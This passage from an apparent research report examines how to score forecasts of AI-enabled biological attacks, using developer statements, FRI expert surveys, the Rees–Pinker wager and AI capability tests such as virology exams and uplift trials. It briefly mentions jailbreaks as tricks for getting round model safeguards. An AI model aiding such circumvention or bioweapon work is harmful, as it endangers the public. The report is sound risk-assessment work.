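An author whose warning scores badly can object that the coder came up with the 80%, and there is evidence that this complaint is fair. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) used the inferred-probability method to compare intelligence reports with a market in which analysts bet on events. Five analysts inferred probabilities from the reports, but each first wrote down a personal forecast on the same question.

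Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, reanalyzed Stastny and Lehner's data and found a correlation of 0.52 between what the analysts believed and what they said the reports meant. Analysts who were better at forecasting also interpreted the reports in ways that made them look more accurate, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five analysts. Mandel thinks these figures rule out Stastny and Lehner's conclusion that the analysts did a reasonable job of putting their own views aside.

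He is probably right that some contamination occurred, but 0.52 overstates it. Even a perfect reader's views would correlate somewhat with the reports' contents, because reader and author were studying the same world. Five people are also too few for the 0.98 to mean much. The simplest improvement is never to ask coders for their own opinion beforehand. Because the field is so divided, recruiting coders from both camps and publishing each camp's average separately would also help.

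A better remedy is to ask the author, before the outcome is known, for a date by which the event would happen and a probability that it will. Asking afterwards is too late. Lehner and colleagues expect forecasters to remember "a fair chance" as a low probability if the event failed to happen and a high one if it did. Some authors will refuse. Lehner and colleagues met forecasters who argued vigorously for imprecise language because they thought numbers suggest false precision.

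If an author won't give a single probability, the scorer can compute the score at both ends of a range, using the author's own range or, if there is none, the coders' lowest and highest readings. Suppose coders read "an attack is likely within five years" as anything from 30% to 80%, a sceptic says 5%, and no attack occurs. The warning scores between 0.09 and 0.64 and the sceptic scores 0.0025, so the sceptic did better on this question under every reading of "likely". If the coders' readings had ranged from 2% to 80%, the result would depend on the reading, and the scorer should record no winner.

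*Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) showed that no single-number score for probability ranges is strictly proper, so none can guarantee that forecasters always do best, and only do best, by stating the range they believe. Reporting a separate score for each end of the range is clumsier, but it exposes an author who claims "0 to 100%", because one end gets a perfect score and the other gets the worst possible one.

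Mandel mentions that a standard list of probability terms makes most of this work unnecessary. US intelligence analysts have an official list of seven expressions of probability, each with a numerical range, and a scorer can use the middle of the range. A biosecurity organization could adopt a similar list for its own warnings.

### "On the cusp"

In April 2025, OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of giving beginners real help with making biological threats that already exist, and it expected them to reach that point soon. The company's *High* threshold for biology refers to this kind of help, which OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) lists as "Assistance to novice actors in creating known bio/chem threats". By June, the company said that its upcoming models would reach High, and Axios reported the forecast in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*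 (2025).

A warning that AI is "on the cusp" of a capability threshold is a forecast with no date and no named source to settle it. If coders read "on the cusp" as an 80% chance by the end of 2025, they would still need to define what counts as reaching the threshold.

The forecast could be scored by OpenAI's own classification. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* reports that the company decided in July 2025 to treat a new product as High, so by this test the forecast came true within months and scores 0.04. But the company added that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice in this way. In December, according to Transformer, it described its newer GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of much the same capability. If the test is instead whether OpenAI had shown by the end of 2025 that its models help novices, the forecast did not come true and scores 0.64.

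The second question is closer to what a reader would have understood in April. The first depends on OpenAI's own decision. That decision may well have been a sensible precaution, but a forecaster shouldn't get much credit for a prediction it can make come true by itself. A "cusp" that lasts from April to December is also too long to be much use for planning. A scorable version would name a test, an outside body to run it and a month.

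### "Unable to rule out"

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that it could not clearly rule out that the model needed ASL-3 protections, as it had been able to do for every earlier model. These are the company's stricter safeguards for models that might substantially help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. The statement was about the evidence, so Anthropic could be right to make it even if the model turned out to be harmless. People often hear "we can't rule it out" as "it probably can", and would wrongly score it as a prediction about the model.

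Let q be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, given the test results so far, and let r be the level below which the developer would call the risk ruled out. "We cannot rule it out" then means

q ≥ r

If r is 5%, the statement is true whether q is 6% or 95%. If a careful trial a year later found that the model gave novices no help, the statement would still have been correct as long as the evidence in May 2025 did not settle the question. A trial that found a lot of help would not show that Anthropic had foreseen it.

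Outside reviewers can score the statement by each estimating q from the developer's test results. If most put it above r, the developer described its evidence correctly. If most put it at 1%, the developer was being overcautious or wanted the attention. The reviewers need to know r in advance and see the test results, which developers often don't publish in full.

Scorers should also consider how thoroughly the developer tested. A company that runs one short test can truthfully say that it can't rule anything out, so the developer should state before testing which result would settle the question.

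Statements that a risk has been ruled out are easier to score than statements of doubt. Anthropic said it had ruled out the risk for its earlier models, and later evidence could contradict that. Suppose a developer clears a model only if the chance that it has crossed the threshold is at most 5%. If the developer clears 20 models, no more than about one should turn out to have crossed it. Three or four would suggest that the standard was looser than the developer claimed.

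If q were 30%, OpenAI's "no definitive evidence" and Anthropic's "cannot rule out" would both be true of the same model, even though they sound like opposite findings.

### If A, then B

Many warnings have the form "if A, then B" or "unless A, B". The studies of intelligence forecasts don't show how to score these. Lehner and colleagues left conditional forecasts out, and Mandel and Barnes did not score the 580 or so that the Canadian analysts made. But people who run forecasting tournaments have a workable rule. They score A as a separate forecast, and they score B only if A happens. If A doesn't happen by its deadline, B is *void* and gets no score.

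Take an invented case. A biosecurity group warns that if a certain AI company removes the biology filter from its chatbot, a wave of misuse will follow. After some questions from a scorer, this becomes:

- A: the company removes the filter by 30 June 2027.
- B: within 12 months of removing it, the company reports that it has banned at least 50 accounts for seeking help with weapons.

The group gives A a 30% chance, and B a 60% chance if A happens. A sceptic gives 10% for each. Their Brier scores would be:

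| What happens | Group on A | Sceptic on A | Group on B | Sceptic on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter stays | 0.09 | 0.01 | void | void |
| Filter goes, 50 or more bans | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Filter goes, fewer than 50 bans | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.01 |

Voiding B when its condition is unmet means the group gets its best expected score by announcing the 60% it believes. The alternatives would distort its forecast. If the scorer treated an unmet condition as a miss, B could come true only when both events happened, and the best announcement would be 18% (0.3 × 0.6). If the scorer followed textbook logic, in which an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, the best announcement would be 88%.

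#### Conditions that never come true

The drawback is that a forecaster can avoid being scored by making warnings conditional on events that never happen. Someone who publishes 20 alarming "if" statements, each with an independent 2% chance that its condition occurs, has a 67% chance of never being scored on the alarming part of any of them.

Scoring A separately limits this, because the forecaster has to state publicly that the condition has a 2% chance. The scorer should also publish how many of each person's forecasts ended up void. Asking for the probability of B if A does *not* happen helps too, because one of the two forecasts then gets a score either way. Suppose the group gives a 20% chance of 50 or more bans in the year after the deadline if the filter stays. If the filter stays and the company bans 70 accounts, that forecast scores 0.64.

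Vague conditions are worse than improbable ones. The WMD Commission's forecast of an attack by the end of 2013 applied only if the world failed to act decisively. Nobody had said how to tell whether the world had done so, so a defender of the forecast can take the lack of an attack as proof that it had. *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of "Superforecasting"* quotes a passage from the book in which the Roman physician Galen reasons the same way about one of his remedies. Galen wrote that everyone who drank it recovered except those it did not help, who all died, and so it "fails only in incurable cases". A condition needs a test that somebody can apply without knowing whether the predicted event happened.

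#### A conditional probability is not a causal claim

Suppose the group's 60% is exactly right. It still doesn't follow that removing the filter would cause a wave of misuse.

Suppose the company will remove its filter only if it has first hired a large team of investigators to watch for misuse. It has a 40% chance of hiring them and, if it does, a 75% chance of then removing the filter, which gives the 30% for A. With investigators, the chance of 50 or more bans in a year is 60%, whether or not the filter is removed. Without them it is 10%, because most misuse goes unnoticed. The chance of 50 or more bans is therefore 60% if the filter is removed and about 17% if it stays. Both figures are correct, but the difference between them is due entirely to the investigators.

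The forecasts "60% if they remove it, 17% if they don't" don't measure what would happen if somebody changed the filter and left everything else alone. A minister would need to know that before deciding whether to forbid the removal. The same caution applies to the expert panel that raised its estimate of epidemic risk on the assumption that AI had matched a team of virologists. Some of the increase could come from experts who took that assumption as a sign that AI might be advancing quickly in general.

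### Excuses, and when to accept them

Even a well-worded forecast can lead to an argument about whether it was wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than ten thousand predictions about 57 countries from political experts, according to a count quoted by Lehner and colleagues. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that experts whose predictions failed rarely said they had been wrong. Instead, they offered seven kinds of defence, each of which is sometimes valid. A defence is a reason rather than an excuse only if the forecaster wrote it down before the outcome.

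| Defence | What the forecaster should have written in advance |
|---|---|
| The conditions for my forecast were not met | The condition, and a test for whether it was met |
| Something unforeseeable intervened | Which outside events would void the forecast |
| I was almost right | What counts as "almost", and how much credit it earns |
| I was wrong only on timing | Probabilities for the later dates as well |
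| Such things can't be predicted | A probability close to the base rate |
| It was the right mistake to make | The honest probability, and separately why one error is worse than the other |
| Unlikely things sometimes happen | The low probability |

People who warned of an attack that didn't happen will be most tempted to defend themselves by saying they were almost right, because police sometimes foil plots. A forecaster should get credit for a foiled plot only if their 2026 forecast said that a plot with those features would count for something.

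Forecasters can easily build the timing defence into a forecast by giving probabilities for several dates. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance of an attack by the end of 2027, 45% by the end of 2030 and 70% by the end of 2035, and an attack comes in 2029. The three forecasts score 0.04, 0.30 and 0.09. Someone who said only "95% by the end of 2027" scores 0.90, and can't claim credit for the 2029 attack because their forecast didn't cover later years.

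Safety advisers naturally lean toward "the right mistake" of overstating a risk, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed attack. That difference in harm can justify recommending precautions when the probability of an attack is 2%, but it doesn't justify reporting the probability as 40%. If an adviser admits to inflating an estimate, the minister has reason to discount the next one too.

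Sceptics will mostly need the last defence, that unlikely things sometimes happen. Someone who put the chance of an attack at 2% can fairly use it if an attack occurs. That forecast gets a logarithmic score of 3.9, which is bad but not enough to discredit the forecaster. The defence becomes less credible with repeated use. If a sceptic gave ten independent events a 2% chance each, and those forecasts were right, the chance of three or more happening would be below one in a thousand.

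## What do registered forecasts and resolvable questions show?

A forecaster who publishes a probability, a date and a test before the outcome can no longer use most of those defences. People have tried this for biological risk in a public bet between two well-known scientists and in two surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well experts and skilled generalists predict. We have learned something from these efforts about how well people forecast AI's abilities, but they haven't yet settled how likely a biological catastrophe is.

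### What registration prevents

A *registered forecast* is a probability that someone records, with its question, before anybody knows the answer. The record keeps the forecaster from misremembering it later. If the record is public, it also stops people from publishing only the forecasts that turn out right. Someone could otherwise write "attack in 2027" in one notebook and "no attack in 2027" in another, then publish the correct one, so a registry should keep every forecast a person makes.

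Forecasters can also register in advance how much a piece of evidence would change their views. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe how FRI asked 77 people to predict the result of a laboratory trial and to say how different results would change their estimates of epidemic risk. Anyone who expected AI to help beginners a lot, and called the trial irrelevant when it didn't, would have to reconcile that with their earlier answer.

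Registering forecasts has worked well for political questions. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock, won a tournament with questions such as whether a ruler would fall or what a commodity would cost. *Research summary prediction polling* reports that the project's best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts across 200 questions. The same crude measure made Finley's tornado forecasts look better than they were, and a proper score would be more informative. But the organisers could compare the teams because every question had a clear answer within a reasonable time.

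### The Rees–Pinker wager

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, predicted on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The casualties had to fall within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. In 2017 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 against him, with the winnings going to charity.

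Rees argued that biotechnology was spreading so fast that thousands or even millions of people would soon be able to cause a disaster, and that regulation would restrain them about as well as drug laws restrain drug users. Pinker replied that few people want senseless destruction, and even fewer also have the skill and discipline to engineer a pathogen. He also thought audiences treat pessimists as serious and optimists as naive, which distorts the odds people give.

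The terms were better than those of most warnings. According to Bob Ostertag, who quotes them on his blog, Rees defined "bioerror" as something inadvertent that has the same effect as a terror attack. Rees also named three health bodies to count the casualties, and the highest count would be used. Ideally, the count would include people who needed hospital treatment and exclude indirect deaths.

Then Covid-19 killed far more than a million people. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so its outcome depended on whether the virus had come from an animal or from a laboratory in Wuhan. The two men had not named anyone to decide that. In the first week of 2021 most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner. He and Rees nevertheless agreed at once to wait for better evidence, according to their joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees 2021). By June they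 thought the bet might never be settled.

In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed on a new rule, under which Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. The writer Matt Ridley, who thinks the virus probably leaked, went through the list in December 2024. Most of the agencies had taken no position, and Public Health England no longer existed. Ridley expected Pinker to win through "bureaucratic inertia". Pinker also expected to win, but told Ridley he put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6.

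Under the 2022 rule, the money should have gone to Pinker's side unless two agencies changed their positions in the last weeks of the year. There seems to be no public report of a payment.

The new rule made the bet resolvable by changing the question from the origin of a disease to whether cautious agencies would publicly commit to a conclusion. Pinker could therefore believe that a leak had probably caused the disease and still expect to win. He and Rees could instead have agreed to divide the stake according to the probability that a neutral panel gave to a leak. If the panel had shared Pinker's estimate of 0.6, 60% of the money would have gone to Rees's charity.

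An even bet also reveals little about how confident either side was, since Rees could have accepted the same terms at 51% or at 99%. If the virus did leak, it's unclear how much that would support his argument. Ridley thinks Covid is exactly what Rees predicted. A leak would fit the definition of bioerror, but Rees said he was mainly worried about large numbers of newly capable people, including "individual weirdos", and an accident at an established research institute could happen without them.

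### How to write a question that settles

A date, a threshold and a named source are the minimum. The wager had all of these for the number of casualties, and it still failed to resolve when it was due. Several further rules would have helped:

- Ask about the event and its cause separately, and say whether accidents count.
- Name a source for each part, and a replacement in case the source closes or stays silent.
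- Set one deadline for the event and a later one for the finding. An investigation of a December attack will rarely finish by New Year.
- Decide beforehand what an unknown cause means: no, void, or a split according to some panel's probability.
- Try the wording on invented outcomes. If two people can't agree on how ten made-up cases would resolve, they won't agree on a real one.

The question offered near the start of this report breaks the third rule, because the attack and the government's finding had the same deadline, 31 December 2027. An attack in November 2027 would almost certainly resolve it as "no". This pair would do better:

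> 1. By 31 December 2030, will the government of the country concerned, or a court there, have publicly found that someone deliberately released a biological agent in 2027 or 2028 and that at least 100 people died of it within six months?
>
> 2. If so, will that government or a court there have found by the same date that the attacker used an AI system to prepare?

Both questions would resolve to "no" if no official body had confirmed the event by the deadline. As the wager showed, this default means forecasters must predict what governments will admit as well as what attackers will do. Anyone who runs the questions should therefore ask forecasters for both the probability that the event happened and the probability that an official body will confirm it. A large gap between the two would show that the forecasts depended heavily on the resolution rule.

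Public forecasting questions often don't specify a cause, which avoids disputes over what caused an event. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has hosted one question on a significant bioterror attack by 2025, and another on whether a novel pathogen will kill more than 25 million people between 2022 and 2031. In late 2024, the site's forecast for the second question was 4%. That question should be fairly easy to resolve, but a natural pandemic would also make the answer "yes", so the outcome will provide little evidence about AI or terrorism.

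Other forecasts give a date but no test. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* gives a timeline in which AI can support novices in acquiring and deploying biological weapons from late 2025 and experts in developing novel ones from late 2026. The dates are specific, and both have now arrived or passed, but people can still argue about whether the forecast was right, because "support" could mean saving an hour of reading or making the whole project possible. To be scored, the timeline would need to specify a trial with a control group and the minimum difference in success that counts as support.

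### The 2025 survey: right about what?

FRI's first survey had better definitions. It ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a TIME article that Wish Pittsburgh reposted. It included 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 27 said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. FRI found the experts among the faculty of leading molecular biology laboratories, at think tanks and at workshops on AI and biosecurity. People who attend such workshops may worry more about the subject than biologists in general.

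Every participant estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again under 13 scenarios about what language models could do. The two annual risks compared earlier are the median expert's estimates, which were 0.3% at baseline and 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the troubleshooting test. Several other capabilities raised the median expert's estimate by a similar amount, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

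Most experts expected AI to reach these levels between 2030 and 2040, and the median respondent thought it would match the virologists only after 2030. FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, then tested current models and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached the virologists' level in April 2025, about two months after the survey closed.

That settled the forecast about timing. A median date after 2030 means that the middle respondent gave less than a 50% chance of a match by the end of 2030, so their Brier score is worse than 0.25. Someone who gave it 20% scores 0.64. FRI resolved its own question, which isn't ideal, but the forecasters had no control over the result. The result also covered only one of 13 capabilities. FRI thought that AI had probably reached a second, which was strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

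The test result does not show whether 0.3% or 1.5% was a sensible estimate of the risk. Experts gave the 1.5% estimate on the condition that AI passed the test, which it now has. But most of them thought at the time that this was at least five years away, and passing so early may mean less than they had imagined, so they may not put the risk at 1.5% now.

FRI's second survey, conducted after April 2025 with a panel of 77, offers a rough check on the earlier conditional forecast. The median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the event was defined slightly more broadly and also counted an outbreak that did $1 trillion of damage. If the conditional forecast had carried over unchanged, the second panel should have started nearer to 1.5%.

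There are several possible explanations. The panels had different compositions, and some members of the second may not have known or cared about the virology result. Developers had also added safeguards by then, which the first panel had expected to help a great deal. People may also give higher numbers when asked to imagine a specific alarming scenario. We can't tell from the two surveys which of these matters most, but together they are a good reason not to treat 1.5% as the experts' current view.

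#### The mitigation scenarios

In another part of the 2025 survey, experts assumed that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. At 50%, their median risk estimate was 1.25%. FRI then asked them to assume two precautions as well. The most capable models would remain proprietary, so that outsiders couldn't download and alter them, and would have defences against "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting round a model's restrictions. Companies selling synthetic DNA and similar material would be legally required to screen their customers and orders.

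With both precautions in place, the median fell to 0.4%. The imagined AI capability had added 0.95 percentage points to the baseline, and the precautions removed 0.85 of them, or about nine-tenths.

This is probably the survey's most useful finding for a minister, because it suggests that people who disagree about how fast AI will improve could still agree on what to do. It is also the hardest part of the survey to check, as is usual with advice.

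### The 2026 study: predicting a laboratory trial

FRI's second study had the advantage that its forecasts could soon be checked against a definite result. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, was running a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks, some with only the internet and others with AI models as well. Before the result was available, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted what share of each trial group would complete all three core tasks.

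| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters, median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters, median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters overestimated both the beginners and the AI. The trial found no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

The overall forecast's error for the AI group is more serious than its error for the internet-only group. About five people succeeded without AI and four with it, so chance had a lot of influence on the percentages. Given sampling error, the underlying success rates could be roughly 3% to 15% without AI and 2% to 13% with it. The 12% forecast for the internet-only group is therefore compatible with the result, but the 27% forecast for the AI group is well outside the range.

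Superforecasters came closest, virologists did worst, and the biosecurity experts' medians lay in between. Parry and colleagues call this ordering robust, which seems too strong. When they compared virologists with everybody else, the difference in forecasts for the AI group had a p-value of 0.065, and the other three comparisons they report had p-values from 0.18 to 0.73, all above the usual threshold of 0.05. They also redrew their samples of forecasters at random many times (bootstrapping) and got the same ordering in more than 75% of the redraws, so nearly a quarter may have given a different one.

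The virologists were also wrong mainly about how well beginners would do. Their median forecasts imply that AI would raise the success rate by 10 percentage points, compared with 8 for the superforecasters. (A difference between medians is only a rough guide to what individuals thought.) The virologists expected AI to multiply the success rate by 1.3 and the superforecasters by 2, so the virologists were closer to the truth on that measure. They seem to have forgotten how hard their own work is for a beginner. This trial does not show that virologists are especially gullible about AI.

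#### From the trial to the risk

The same people had estimated the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. FRI then picked the 15 people whose forecasts about the trial were most accurate on 12 questions with known answers. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. Their median risk estimate was 0.18%.

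The people who understood the trial best were slightly less worried than the rest, but the difference was tiny compared with the disagreement within the whole panel. Parry and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of the top fifth was arbitrary.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 answered again, this time knowing the trial result. Thirty kept their risk estimates, 26 lowered them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and among the 15 most accurate forecasters it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The range of answers narrowed considerably, which Parry and colleagues attribute to the trial result and to seeing one another's forecasts. That agreement warrants some caution, because people also move towards a group's average when they have learned nothing new.

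FRI also asked how a stronger result would change the risk estimate. If a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate would be 0.7% instead of 0.3%. A success rate five times as high with AI would thus slightly more than double the estimated risk. If 50% succeeded with AI, the estimate would be 1.3%.

At first sight the forecasters seem to be discounting the trial heavily. But those answers lie close to a straight line:

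risk ≈ 0.2% + 0.02 × s

Here s is the percentage of beginners who succeed with AI, and the result is also a percentage. At s = 5 the formula gives 0.3%, at 25 it gives 0.7%, and at 50 it gives 1.2%, close to the panel's 1.3%. On this reading, beginners' laboratory skill accounts for 0.1 points of the present 0.3%, and that part grows fivefold when their success rate does. The other 0.2 points would come from dangers that a trial of beginners doesn't measure, such as trained scientists, states and accidents. The figures are group medians, so individual forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but the formula shows that it can be coherent to expect a fivefold rise in beginners' success to roughly double the risk.

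Accidents belong on that list because FRI's definition of "human-caused" in this study covers accidental releases as well as deliberate ones. A laboratory leak in 2028 that killed 100,000 people would count as an outbreak even if nobody involved had used a chatbot. The forecasters with the highest estimates would then score best, including those who worried only about terrorism.

The definition also affects how large the effect of AI looks. Suppose the 2025 panel understood "human-caused" in the same way, half of its 0.3% baseline came from accidents, and AI left accidents unchanged. The risk of a deliberate attack would then rise ninefold, from 0.15% to 1.35%, compared with the fivefold rise in the published figures. Righetti avoids this problem by estimating only epidemics caused by lone attackers. FRI could avoid it by asking about accidents and attacks separately. It should also say how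 its questions would resolve if an outbreak's origin were disputed. Otherwise, it may have to settle its forecasts the way Rees and Pinker settled theirs.

In the follow-up survey's new forecasts, the median forecaster expects 7% of the AI group to succeed if someone repeats the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. Neither forecast can be scored unless someone runs the trial again. Even then, 7% and 11% would be hard to distinguish in a trial of the same size, because the difference is about three people in a group of 77.

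### Two panels, opposite errors

The first panel of experts expected AI to take longer than it did to match virologists on a test, and the second overestimated how much AI would help beginners with lab work. People who warn about AI can therefore cite the first panel's error, while sceptics can cite the second's.

Both findings can be right, because answering difficult questions is different from getting a beginner through eight weeks of practical work. A forecaster who assumes that one follows closely from the other will tend to predict the first too late or overestimate the second. This pattern rests on only one clearly resolved capability and one trial. The panels also differed, so nobody has shown that the same people make both errors. FRI could easily check by asking a single panel to forecast both test scores and trial results.

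The studies have so far shown a great deal about what forecasters believe about the risk itself, but nothing about who is right. A 2028 without an attack would barely change that.

### Scoring forecasts that will not resolve soon

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method for questions of this sort, including those about the effects of policies that governments may never adopt. Organisers recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two teams that don't communicate. They pay each person according to how close their forecast, f, is to the other team's median forecast, m, with the payment falling as (f − m)² grows.

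For a policy, the organisers ask forecasters to predict the outcome as things stand and the outcome if the policy starts immediately and everything else stays the same. This wording avoids the problem described earlier with the chatbot filter, where a conditional forecast also reflects the effect of whatever made the policy likely.

The hope is that someone who expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth has no better strategy than to work hard too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer the stable "Schelling point", the answer people would choose if they had to agree without communicating.

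But the payment rule also allows people to settle on worse answers. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize only if they give the same answer to how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all write 500 million after serious modelling, 100 million after a quick search, or zero after no work, and in each case no one would gain by switching alone. They would settle on the serious answer if they all knew that at least one of them would do the work regardless, and if they expected careful people to reach the same figure.

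#### How well it worked

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 with questions that would resolve within a month, on topics such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first group could win prizes for accuracy under the Brier rule, and the second for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters. The third could win only through a prize draw.

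The main measure of error was in standard deviations, with lower scores being better. The median score was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the prize-draw group. When Karger and colleagues counted people's full ranges of uncertainty as well as their central guesses, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group, and the difference was statistically significant. The reciprocal group still did clearly better than the group with no reason to be accurate.

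The target panel was very accurate, with a median of −0.87, and predicting the forecasts of a panel like that is nearly the same as predicting the truth. Nobody knows whether such a panel exists for biological catastrophes, because superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve.

In a second study, in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters each estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from Covid. The teams' rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined baseline forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the country reported about 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and the true figure had passed 316,000 by the end of September. The rankings may still have been sound, since people can misjudge the size of an epidemic but correctly judge which measures help most. Some later research supported the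 low rankings for contact tracing and a ban on large gatherings, but there was weaker support for the teams' favourite single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order.

#### Predicting the other forecasters

The main flaw is that the method pays people to predict other forecasters. Karger and colleagues include this in their own model. They assume that a forecaster cares somewhat about the truth, with weight α, and somewhat about the prize, with weight π. If she believes x and expects the others to say y, her best answer is

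f = (αx + πy) / (α + π)

If a forecaster thinks the others are unbiased, she expects their forecast to match her own belief, so she reports what she believes. But if she puts the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.1%, expects the other team to say 1%, and cares four times as much about the prize as about the truth, she should report 0.82%. Of the 19 people who answered a survey after the Covid tournament, seven admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, by about 15% on average.

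That was a fairly small distortion, but the method would be easier to distort in biosecurity, where published estimates are few and well known. Two teams that want to match each other could both choose FRI's 0.3% without doing their own analysis, and a scorer might mistake their agreement for confirmation.

Secret or unusual knowledge is a harder problem. Karger and colleagues argue that large teams solve it, because if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But if only a few intelligence officers know the fact, each person's chance of finding it might be 0.1%. The other team would then miss it 95% of the time, and a forecaster who knew it would do best to ignore it.

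In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend supplementing ordinary accuracy scores with reciprocal scores. For FRI's mitigation scenarios, the same people would forecast next year's laboratory trials, scored by the Brier rule, and the effect of DNA screening, scored by the reciprocal rule. A team's scores on the trials would give some indication of whether its forecast of the effect of screening was worth matching.

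## Can tests of AI capability stand in for attacks?

Laboratory trials and other tests of AI give results within months, and other researchers can repeat them. A *capability proxy* is a measured ability of an AI system, or of people using it, that a scorer uses as evidence in place of an attack. Proxies can settle much of the argument about what AI can do, but an attack also depends on things that have little to do with AI.

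### From a test score to an attack

Suppose a chatbot does very well on a virology exam. Several more things have to be true before anyone is harmed:

| Link | What has to be true | What can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The AI system gives correct, useful advice | Question benchmarks |
| Practical success | Real users can turn the advice into results | Laboratory trials |
| Access | The system answers despite its safeguards | Refusal tests |
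| Intent | Someone who could do this also wants to | No test; only case histories and judgement |
| Materials | That person gets the supplies and equipment | Rarely part of an AI test |
| Deployment | The attack works and people fall ill | At most, a written plan that experts grade |

A proxy is evidence only for the links it measures. Someone who marks "AI will help a terrorist kill thousands" as correct because a model passed an exam has checked the link in the first row and assumed the other five. Proxies suit the claim "AI can coach a beginner through laboratory work" much better, because it needs only the first two rows.

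### When a result is informative

A test result supports a warning to the extent that it is more probable if the warning is true than if it is false. The ratio of these two probabilities is the same likelihood ratio used to measure the evidence from a year without an attack.

Take the coaching claim and a written exam on laboratory problems. If chatbots really can coach beginners, a chatbot will almost certainly pass, say with 99% probability. If they can't, it may well pass anyway, because it could know the answers and still fail to get a beginner through the work. Call that 80%. The numbers are invented, but any plausible ones give a similar pattern:

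pass: 0.99 / 0.80 ≈ 1.24 to 1 in favour of the claim

fail: 0.20 / 0.01 = 20 to 1 against it

A low score on the exam is strong evidence against the claim, but a high score does almost nothing to confirm it. Luca Righetti, writing for the AI testing organisation METR (2026), explains that developers used to be able to cite models' below-expert scores as a reason to think the risk was low. They can no longer do so because models now outscore the experts.

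Even a perfect test of one step toward an attack can shift beliefs about the overall risk only so far. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that chatbots can coach beginners if the annual risk of an attack is high, and a 45% chance if it is low. Proof that they can would favour the high-risk view by 2 to 1, and a larger trial couldn't raise that ratio. Proof that they can't would favour the low-risk view by 5.5 to 1.

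### Exams

The best-known exam in this field is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. It has 322 questions on troubleshooting experiments, a skill people usually learn in the lab. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts took portions of it and averaged 22%. Recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialities.

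Beginners who took the test with AI help scored 28%, which was higher than the average expert's score but only about half what the models scored on their own. The beginners either didn't ask the right questions or didn't recognise the right answers. A developer that reports only the model's own score omits this gap.

### Plans on paper

In a planning trial, some participants use an AI model and others use only the internet. Each writes a plan for part of an attack, and experts grade it. OpenAI published an early trial in 2024, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Biologists with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points out of 10 higher for accuracy than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. RAND's 2024 trial also found no significant difference, though its participants used public models that sometimes refused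 to help.

In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, participants with the model scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. Anthropic considered this result when it decided that it could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards.

The 2.53 figure is a ratio of average marks, not of the number of people able to make a weapon. Average marks rising from 20 to about 51 out of 100 would give that ratio, even if every plan still contained a mistake that made it useless. Anthropic said that even the best plan in an earlier trial had critical mistakes of this sort. Ratios from different trials also can't be compared directly. In a later Anthropic trial, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with a newer model and 0.37 without it. That ratio is only 1.7, but the participants knew more to begin with, so the lower ratio doesn't mean the newer model was less capable.

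Planning trials are the only proxies here that address deployment, and they do so only through written plans. The graders have never seen such a plan succeed, so nobody knows how well their scores would predict success.

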